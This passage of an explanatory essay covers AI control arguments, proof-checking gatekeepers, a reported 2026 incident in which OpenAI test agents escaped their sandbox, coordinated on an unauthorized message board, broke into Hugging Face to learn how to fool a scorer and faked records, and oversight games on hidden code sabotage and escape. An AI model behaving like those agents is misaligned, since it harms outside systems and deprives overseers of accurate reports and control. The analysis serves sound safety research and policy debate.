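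Checking whether a system is safe may take too long even where it is possible. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) reports a proof that this problem is coNP-complete, even if people tolerate some errors. In such a problem, an example of harm is easy to confirm once someone has found it, but showing that none exists may take time that grows exponentially with the size of the system. This is the worst case, and chip designers routinely solve large problems of the same kind because real circuits have structure that a program can exploit. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would have such structure. *The Alignment Trap* adds that a developer cannot train an AI to avoid rare disasters by showing it many examples, because few examples exist.

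*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) also argues from the halting problem that perfect alignment is unattainable. It proposes living with many AIs that have different aims, so that none can dominate. To test the idea, the researchers had language models debate ten ethical questions while contrarian participants tried to change the models' opinions. Openly available models shifted their opinions far more than commercial ones, which the researchers take as a sign of healthy diversity. But the experiment measured opinions, not whether one AI would stop another from doing harm. A model whose opinions shift easily may also be easier for a criminal to persuade.

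### Four ways to tell a car to stop

Yampolskiy starts from what people mean by control. He imagines a passenger in a self-driving car who says, "Please stop the car!" The car could respond in four ways:

| Kind of control | What the car does |
| --- | --- |
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway |
| Implicit | Pulls over at the first safe place |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to the next rest stop |
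| Delegated | Does not wait for an order, and stops at a gym because the passenger would benefit from exercise |

Under explicit control, the passenger is in charge but may die because of a badly worded order. Under delegated control, the car makes the decisions and may keep the passenger safe. Yampolskiy treats the other two types of control as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control. As machines become more capable, he expects them to act more independently and people to control them less, so that humanity will be "either protected or respected, but not both".

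This tension is real, but the example does not show that it must get worse. The second car is safer than the first and follows the passenger's intent more closely because it understands more. Greater ability can therefore improve safety and control together, at least for a while. Safety and control conflict when the machine's judgment differs from the person's and only one can prevail. Yampolskiy thinks this is bound to happen, because a superintelligent adviser with our values would be of little use. But a good doctor shares her patient's wish to be healthy and is useful because she knows more about how to achieve it.

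His most formal argument is a paradox in which an explicitly controlled AI is given the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has done what it was told. He concludes that it is not under control in either case. The paradox shows that no machine could obey every possible command. But no soldier or servant could carry out this order either, and a self-driving car that replied that the order made no sense would still stop when its passenger asked it to.

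Yampolskiy claims to have proved only that people cannot have both safety and control with complete certainty. He allows that a system that trades some capability for some control could be very beneficial and pose only a limited risk. He also cites an old result from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, which also rules out only perfect control. A regulator that responds to errors can never remove them all, because it would then have no information to act on. A thermostat has this flaw, since it acts only after the room has begun to cool, but it still keeps the house warm.

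In the weightier part of his case, about the burden of proof, he complains that researchers assume the control problem has a solution, though none has proved that it does. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom he quotes at length, made the opposite complaint, that anyone who calls safe AI impossible is making a claim about every mind that anyone could ever design, which a single counterexample would refute. Neither side has the general proof that its position requires.

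### No failures for a century

Yampolskiy's later argument relies less on paradox. As *Why They Disagree* (2025) presents it, permanent control of a superintelligence would be a "perpetual safety machine", as impossible as perpetual motion. Developers would have to write the most complex software ever made without any bugs, and keep it bug-free for a hundred years or more while it learned, modified itself and dealt with malicious people. The system might also store pieces of its code elsewhere, where no proof about the original would cover them. Humanity would get only one attempt, as he had already argued in 2020.

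This argument holds against the objection that control need not be perfect, because small yearly risks add up, as they do with nuclear war. If the yearly risk stays constant, however low it is, failure eventually becomes almost certain.

But the risk need not stay constant. If it were 1 percent in the first year and halved every year after that, the total risk over all future years would be less than 2 percent. The laws of physics forbid perpetual motion, but no known law prevents people from reducing a risk faster than it accumulates. To do that, they would have to learn quickly from small failures, and most bugs would have to be survivable. Both seem less likely if a superintelligence is looking for the bugs.

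### An AI that has to prove its plans are safe

Some researchers have tried to use mathematical proof to show that an AI is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs that each have three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the AI meets the specification, according to the world model.

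The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm, as regulators require for aircraft and nuclear power stations. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but engineers later developed better theory and reduced failures to less than 0.4 percent per decade. Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone cannot achieve this kind of improvement for AI. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Tests also cannot rule out hidden cheating by the AI.

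Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, explains the usual design in a comment on Nora Ammann's essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The AI may do any calculations, but it must supply a proof that each plan meets the specification. A simple program, the gatekeeper, checks the proof and blocks any plan without a valid one. The halting problem is no obstacle because the gatekeeper doesn't have to determine what an arbitrary program will do. The AI has to find the proof, which may be extremely hard, but checking it is comparatively easy.

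A proof is only as reliable as the specification and the world model behind it. Omohundro's example is a machine that makes DNA to order, which a hostile AI might use to build a virus. He would have a board of experts list the permitted sequences and a gatekeeper block all others, so the gatekeeper would not have to work out which DNA is dangerous. Keeping a list is manageable and avoids the hopeless task of defining harm, but the gatekeeper would block harmless sequences that the experts have not yet approved.

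Such a list is much harder to write for advice or conversation. One critic, who had attended the workshop where researchers drafted the paper, called the approach "vaporware" and thought it suited only well-understood, closed domains. Another asked how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology. Without that specification, Vinge's imprisoned machine, which escapes by giving useful advice, could try to do so.

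Ammann answers that a world model can be accurate without being exact. A model in which the temperature always stays below 50 degrees may be accurate even though it cannot predict the exact temperature. Engineers can then prove that a machine is safe at any temperature below 50. This works if people know what limits the world will stay within. A model loose enough to allow for everything people might do or believe could be too vague for engineers to prove anything useful with it.

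The best evidence that proofs can protect real systems comes from conventional software. In a program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, engineers built a helicopter's computer system around components they had proved correct, including a small operating-system core called seL4. Expert hackers attacked it repeatedly, and the verified components withstood the attacks. But Ammann notes that the work needed to prove software correct has historically grown much faster than the software itself. She hopes AI will change that by writing the proofs.

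Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out in 2024 to show that advanced AI could work under such guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. It changed course in late 2025 because, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general AI models were improving so fast that it no longer made sense to pay a team to develop specialized ones. The agency moved £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs. It now concentrates on securing software and infrastructure against attack. For a first demonstration, its director favored a provably correct firewall for systems such as power grids.

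By May 2026 Ammann, who now directs the program, also thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Mathematics does not rule gatekeepers out, but they make AI slower and more limited, so the competitive pressure that Vinge described discourages their use.

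## The 2026 Hugging Face breach and how well AI can be overseen

Leading AI companies train their models to behave well, test them before release and monitor part of what they do, without waiting for mathematical proofs of safety. These methods failed at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

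### What the agents did

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test with 898 problems, to measure how well its models could attack computer systems. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. To see the models' full abilities, it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Most of the agents in the breach used a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

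OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of those agents later took part in the attack (summarized in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
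| --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| July 4–8 | The agents' activity causes an outage; OpenAI repairs the affected system and resumes testing |
| July 10–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face, which has detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems, discloses it |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
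| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents attacked Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its responsibility |

On July 17 OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had broken in to get the test's answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had found a general way to cheat within four hours. But they had read about the test online and concluded that its automatic scorer might reject answers obtained by cheating. Their most common reason for joining the attack was instead to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its version of the scorer did not in fact check how an agent had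 reached its answer, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the people who set the task did not intend. OpenAI traced it partly to training. During one training run that helped produce the research model, agents probed their surroundings and sent one another unauthorized messages more and more often, and the training reinforced some of the probing. The agents also rarely gave up. The problems included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the problems discussed on the message board.

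The breach was an accident, because no one at OpenAI directed it, but it also involved hidden cheating. The agents tried to falsify records of their own actions. More than 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators studied contained faked output, although every example they saw was a simple trial and easy to notice. Greenblatt reports that the agents mostly tried to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Some agents read the message board and refused to join in, and one wrote that the others' behavior was "clearly unethical".

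### Monitors that were not running

OpenAI already had a tool that might have prevented the attack. Its models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act, and the company used other AI systems to read it and flag dangerous plans. These monitors covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. When OpenAI later ran its current monitors on the records, it found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT.

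These results suggest that ordinary precautions would have helped a great deal. But OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight from the investigation, so they may do less well against new kinds of behavior. The outside investigators did not check OpenAI's claims, because their agreement with the company covered only the agents' behavior between July 7 and July 13, not its safeguards.

OpenAI could stop the tests but did not know that it needed to, much like the owner of a fast machine whom Wiener described, who had a working off switch but did not know when to press it. The people who handled the outage in July did not know what their colleagues had seen in May. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and testing in which its more capable models use software tools. When the most serious alerts go off, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that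 the alert is false. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents adopted a new method of attack within hours, so a 30-minute limit would probably have been fast enough. OpenAI wants the shutdown to be automatic eventually.

### Misalignment or corporate misbehavior

In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body of 40 experts, published an assessment of the breach. Its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said people could lose control of an AI if it had a misaligned goal, was capable enough to pursue it and worked in an environment that let it do so. Researchers had warned of this combination for years. In the panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio said all three conditions had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

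The panel thought the immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Better security might not be enough, because such agents might come to understand the safeguards and plan around them. The panel's summary of its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It says only that stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones.

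Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject this account. They argue that the system did exactly what OpenAI built it to do, because a harmful shortcut is the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces few rules. In their view, blaming the model shifts responsibility away from the company and encourages a search for technical fixes, when governments could hold the company liable instead. They also warn against treating the agents' messages as evidence of motives, because a language model writes whatever is plausible given its training data and the text it is given.

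Their first point is compatible with misalignment. Wiener's bottle factory also did what its owner built it to do, and it ruined him. The agents pursued a high score instead of what OpenAI wanted the score to measure, and OpenAI carelessly let them. The disagreement is about which remedy matters more. Liability would give companies a reason to switch their monitors on. But the panel pointed out that it is hard to establish what counts as reasonable care with advanced AI, and that some losses could be too large for any one company to cover. OpenAI can compensate Hugging Face for a break-in, but a catastrophe would be such a loss. An article in Tech Policy Press therefore proposes a new criminal offense for companies.

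Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. That is a reason to be careful with the panel's judgments, though its account of the events relies on reports that OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR published.

The exact wording of the agents' instructions, which OpenAI had not published when Forlini wrote, would help to decide between the two readings. If the agents were clearly told to stay inside the test environment, their behavior is stronger evidence of misalignment, but the company looks more at fault if they were told to succeed by any means. Internal records could also help by showing why the warning in May went no further. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones,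 or at least review the investigations, to find out how the behavior arose from training and the conditions of use.

It would also help to test every company's models under conditions as loose as OpenAI's. If they all broke out, the conditions would be the main problem, but if some stopped and reported that the task was impossible, training would matter too. After the breach, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three intrusions it had missed, from environments it had wrongly believed were sealed. Meta made a similar disclosure. So neither the carelessness nor the behavior was unique to OpenAI.

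The hundredfold drop that OpenAI measured under ChatGPT's instructions and software shows how much the conditions matter. There is less evidence about the models themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public, took the same test, and Greenblatt estimates that it accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity. Its training may have made it less inclined to take part, but the low share is weak evidence of that unless we know how many of the agents used each model.

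Even a model that rarely cheated could cause another breach. If 1,200 agents each had a 1 percent chance of cheating, 12 would cheat on average. In July, one agent set up the message board, and more than 50 others were using it within a few hours.

### When the checker is weaker

OpenAI's monitors did well on the records partly because the agents described what they were doing in words the monitors could interpret. People may eventually have to check systems much more capable than themselves, with help from AI models that are also weaker than those systems. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight.

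Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much a weaker checker is at a disadvantage. They had language models play games in which one side, the overseer, tries to catch or contain the other. As in chess, each player gets a rating based on its results, and the difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*A* − *O*)/400))

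Here *A* is the rating of the AI under oversight and *O* is the overseer's rating, both for that particular game.

| How far the overseer's rating is behind | Chance that the overseer wins |
| --- | --- |
| 0 points | 50% |
| 100 points | 36% |
| 200 points | 24% |
| 400 points | 9% |
| 800 points | 1% |

General ability helps a model more in some oversight games than in others. Engels and colleagues compared each model's game ratings with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which answers people prefer. They assumed that general ability makes no difference below some minimum, then improves play steadily, and stops helping once a player is as good as the game allows. When models hid sabotage in code, greater ability helped the saboteurs more than the inspectors. In debates, where an overseer judges which of two AIs is right, greater ability helped the judge but not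 the debaters.

They then asked whether a chain of overseers would do better. People would use a weak model they trust to check a slightly stronger one, and each model that passed would check the next. Each check is easier because the two models are closer in ability, but every check has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances for each check.

Suppose the strongest AI is 400 points above the first overseer and general ability helps both sides equally. If the game favors neither side, a single check succeeds 9 percent of the time. A chain of two checks, each across a gap of 200 points, does worse because each check succeeds 24 percent of the time and both succeed only 6 percent of the time. If the game instead gives the overseer an advantage worth 400 points, a single check succeeds 50 percent of the time, while each check in the chain succeeds 76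 percent of the time and both succeed 58 percent of the time. A chain therefore helps only if the game favors the overseer.

Using the best number of checks for each game, Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed across a general gap of 400 points:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Judge which of two AIs is right | 51.7% |
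| Mafia | Find the hidden culprit in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The rates generally fall further as the gap grows. A judge who guessed would be right half the time, so the result for debate is less encouraging than it looks. By comparison, American nuclear regulators want the risk of damage to a reactor's core to stay below one in 10,000 a year. Yampolskiy stressed that the chance of failure also adds up over time. If each new generation of AI had a 10 percent chance of defeating its overseers, the overseers would more likely than not have failed by the seventh generation.

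These percentages are not forecasts for real systems, because the models were told to misbehave, people could often spot the sabotage easily, and another language model decided who had won the wargames. Real overseers may have advantages that the games left out, such as access to a system's chain of thought and many chances to catch it misbehaving. But these advantages may not grow as fast as the systems' capabilities, and a capable AI that knew about its monitors might write misleading reasoning.

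Interpretability is the study of the internal workings of AI models. It aims to let researchers see what a model is computing, which would let them rely less on what it writes. Even a partial view could reveal that a model's writing does not match its computation. But unless researchers could explain the whole model, they could not be sure that the rest of it was harmless.

### Letting AI do the safety research

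If people are too slow or too few to solve these problems, AI might do some of the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to work on one form of the oversight problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They scored each method by the share of the performance gap it closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on the correct answers. Nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 out of 1 on a chat dataset after 800 hours of combined work. Anthropic put the cost at about $18,000.

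The agents could improve so quickly because the researchers had the correct answers and could tell them how well each attempt did. Nobody will have correct answers to check a superintelligence's work against when that work is beyond human understanding.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten problems that standard tests can measure, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around a model's safeguards. The agents proposed training methods and data, tried them on small open models, and kept what improved the test scores without making the models much less capable. According to Anthropic, the agents found a fix for all ten problems. On deception, their best method closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, while human researchers closed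 20 percent.

The comparison with humans may be somewhat unfair, because the 28 experienced researchers only contributed ideas, while the agents could keep testing and revising theirs. A greater worry is that the agents could have learned to improve the scores without improving the models' behavior, which is how the agents at OpenAI approached their test. Chen and colleagues guarded against this by checking the best methods on tests the agents had not seen and on simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. The methods still worked in these checks and on models up to 4.7 times larger, but the gap between today's models and a superintelligence could be far greater.

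Choosing what to research is harder to score. Also in August, Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* tested whether AI models could tell good safety research from bad by showing them pairs of proposals and asking which one experienced researchers had preferred. To get reliable labels, the team had the researchers discuss their disagreements and kept only the 92 pairs on which opinions were strong. Anthropic estimates that a human researcher would agree with the labels 77 percent of the time, while the best model agreed with them 60 percent of the time.

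With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so even the best model may not have done better than guessing. The result does show that the models were worse than people at predicting which proposals researchers prefer. However, those preferences could be wrong, since nobody has carried out all the proposals to see which work.

AI agents are therefore already useful for fixing safety problems that people know how to measure. They have not shown that they can decide which problems matter, and the most dangerous alignment failures might be ones that no one has thought to measure. People could choose the problems and leave the rest to the agents, but progress would then still depend on human judgment.

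### Expert judgments

Experts disagree widely about how likely powerful AI is to escape human control. In 2025 Engels and colleagues collected some of their estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, considered loss of control the default outcome. Amodei put the chance at 10 to 20 percent in 2023, and Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thought it negligible. The UN panel found no reliable estimate. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and said that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible.

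The more worried experts can cite the breach as a real case in which agents attacked another company for the sake of a score, without being told to. Those who are less worried can point out that basic monitoring would probably have caught the agents. More tests of the same kind cannot settle the question, because a model that had learned to recognize tests would also score well. Researchers would need tests that models cannot distinguish from real work, or monitors of models' internal activity reliable enough to show whether a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test.

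## The White House accord of 2026 and the laws around it

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and posted a statement accusing the leaders of AI companies of "gambling with our lives". By the end of the month, three of those leaders had called for slower development, and six companies had signed a safety agreement at the White House. Politicians have rarely had a better opportunity to limit a technology, because some of the companies they would regulate were asking for limits.

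### The call to slow down

On September 12 Amodei argued in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that the industry had to improve its models more slowly. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Amodei feared recursive self-improvement, in which AI models develop better versions of themselves, could outrun companies' ability to control it. He cited the attacks by OpenAI's agents that summer. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, backed him the same day.

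Amodei wanted companies to slow down together, with the government's help, and to agree on common safety standards. On his own, he took a smaller step by committing Anthropic to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Altman also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law, or for an exemption from the antitrust rules that restrict agreements between competitors.

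Permanent evaluators could do more than the investigators OpenAI called in after the Hugging Face breach. Those investigators' agreement covered only one week of the agents' behavior. An evaluator with access to the company in May might have heard about the first warning and asked what was done about it. But evaluators who depend on a company for their access have a reason not to embarrass it, unless they are free to publish what they find.

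Both companies kept developing stronger models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9 and sold shares to the public ten days later. Amodei had not offered to slow down alone, so this broke no promise. Altman postponed OpenAI's stock offering until the company could "make confident safety decisions". But Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

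### Four layers of checks

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. That day he also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so despite its title, the accord covers today's most advanced models as well as machines that outperform the best humans.

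Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of checks that each company should have:

| Who checks | What they do |
| --- | --- |
| The teams running internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems |
| A separate internal team | Confirms that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal |
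| An outside auditor or evaluator | Judges independently whether the controls work |
| An independent committee of the board | Receives reports from all the others and makes sure the company acts on them |

This design is sensible because the first layer covers training as well as public use, and the Hugging Face breach happened in a test that OpenAI's monitors did not cover. A second team might have noticed that the monitors were not switched on. The problem also extended beyond OpenAI. By the time of the signing, Anthropic had reported four cases of its own models entering other organizations' systems without permission.

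The accord sets no penalties, names no enforcer and does not require companies to publish what their auditors find. Each company chooses its own auditor, and the auditor's warnings go no further than the company's board. Banks have similar internal controls, auditors and board committees, but regulators can also examine their records and fine them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

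The accord was the second voluntary agreement in two months. In August the White House had agreed on a framework with many of the same companies but kept its contents private, which annoyed smaller developers, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). On October 4 Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

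### The argument over self-policing

When a reporter asked Trump why the public should trust technology executives to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vance preferred to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. Others in the party warned that regulation could make the United States lose its lead over China. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, thought the accord was a positive step in many ways but left questions open.

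The history of gene splicing supports part of this case, because the National Institutes of Health (NIH) could revise its guidelines faster than Congress could have revised a law. AI is changing faster than gene splicing did, and companies know more about their own models than any official does. But the NIH could withdraw a scientist's grant, and did, while the White House has no comparable power over the six companies under the accord.

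The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* makes this its central objection. It calls the safeguards sensible but expects a pledge worded with "believe" and "should" to slow nobody down while racing ahead is more profitable than avoiding safety failures. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) likewise argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, asked whether companies approaching the largest stock offerings in history would regulate themselves when they could maximize the offerings' value instead.

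The accord may have slightly more force than its critics say. American regulators can sue companies that deceive customers with public promises, and shareholders sometimes sue directors who ignored warnings. A board committee that receives an auditor's report can no longer say it did not know about the problems the report describes. But these remedies come after the harm, and a company can weaken them by promising little.

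### Bills that one senator could stop

While the executives were at the White House, Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass a binding alternative. His Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable standards. Developers of the most advanced models would have to give the board access at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report any safety incident within 30 days, or within 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

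Warner asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he thought the bill gave the board and the department too much power, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal rules to deal with the growing patchwork of state laws, and he described AI development as a race with China.

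The race with China is a weaker objection to this bill than it sounds. A 45-day delay would be half of the American lead if Chinese models are about three months behind, but it would hold up only a model's release, not the research on its successor. A developer could also shorten the delay by handing the model over while still running its own tests.

The bill's weakness is its focus on release. The 45-day review would not have applied to the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach. The board's security standards might have covered the test, and a duty to report incidents might have led OpenAI to share the May warning outside the company, if it had recognized the warning as an incident.

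Senators never voted on the bill, so the failure of a request for unanimous consent does not show that most of them opposed it. Opposition did not simply follow party lines. Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked another AI bill, from his fellow Republican John Kennedy of Louisiana, and the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley wanted mandatory testing before release. Warner said he had not met a member of either party who thought Congress should do nothing.

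Senators found it harder to agree on what to do. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block dangerous models, but would also have overridden state AI laws. Two House members, one from each party, had proposed a similar trade in June that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). By the morning of the accord, the bipartisan Senate talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

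Warner promised to keep trying but expected Congress to stay away until after the November 3 elections (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). In October, House and Senate Democrats proposed further plans, including one that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Bills that this Congress does not pass will lapse when the next one meets in January 2027. The Democrats' victory in the elections may improve the chances of a stricter law, but Trump could still veto it.

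Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on October 16. The bill would let the government block a model only if it persuaded a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would not require outside evaluators to have a license. Safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The imminent-risk test would be hard to meet, because there may be little evidence before a model's release of what it will do. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said that wording was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it. The court requirement fits badly with the aircraft-style rules Amodei had recommended, under which a regulator could stop a release without first proving that disaster was near.

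### California, New York and Europe

Because Congress has not acted, the binding rules for advanced AI in America come from the states. California passed the first such law in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's law, the RAISE Act, is similar but allows 72 hours to report incidents.

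Both laws rely mainly on disclosure, and neither requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Europe's AI Act goes further, because the European Commission can order a company to reduce a serious risk and, if necessary, to withdraw a model from the European market.

| Law | Models covered | Largest penalty | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
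| New York's RAISE Act | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models | Generally those trained with more than 10^25 operations | 3 percent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | Rules in force since August 2025; Commission able to impose fines since August 2026 |

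A company with $50 billion in annual sales would risk a penalty of at most $1 million for a violation in California but up to $1.5 billion in Europe. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fell below California's frontier-model threshold of 10^26 operations, but many could have exceeded Europe's lower threshold.

The European law also has gaps. It largely exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, so it might not have covered the research model in the Hugging Face breach. It also left much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. A year later, Meta and xAI both signed the White House accord, which had no regulator to enforce it.

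The state laws have survived repeated attempts to block them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Companies fairly complain that fifty different sets of rules would be expensive to follow. But overriding the state laws before Congress has agreed on a replacement would leave the country with only the accord.

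### Companies that held back

In a policy adopted in 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough, a stronger promise than any in the accord. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone if competitors kept going. Anthropic kept its safety measures, and it now publishes reports on the risks its models pose.

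Kaplan's reasoning is the same as Joliot-Curie's in 1939, when he refused to keep his fission results secret because he doubted that other laboratories would. It may be correct, since less careful companies would lead if the most careful one stopped. But a promise to pause matters most when rivals are racing, and Anthropic withdrew its promise because they were. Seven months later Amodei was asking governments to help arrange a collective slowdown.

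In late September, OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to The News International's *Tech CEOs meet Trump as AI slowdown calls intensify* (2026). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. No law required the postponement, and OpenAI gave up revenue and publicity by making it. In November, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

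The delay is a better example of restraint than any statement made that month, but it was short and came when OpenAI was under intense scrutiny. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on September 29 that people inside OpenAI had warned about safety months before the first attacks and that executives had dismissed the warnings. A company that can stop a release on its own judgment can also choose to go ahead, and outsiders usually learn of the decision only afterwards.

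### Washington, Beijing and the United Nations

No American law can bind a Chinese developer, so a lasting slowdown would need China's cooperation. American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In his essay, Amodei called for broader agreements, though he acknowledged that getting China to cooperate would be difficult.

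The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported in early October that Trump had turned the idea down despite progress at a summit with Xi. His refusal left American companies in an awkward position, because the administration cited competition with China as a reason not to regulate them but declined to seek an agreement that might have made the competition less dangerous. It may have doubted that China would keep such an agreement, or thought that the United States would win the race. Baruch's team had also been content with no deal, but it expected a lead of decades, while the American lead in AI is only months.

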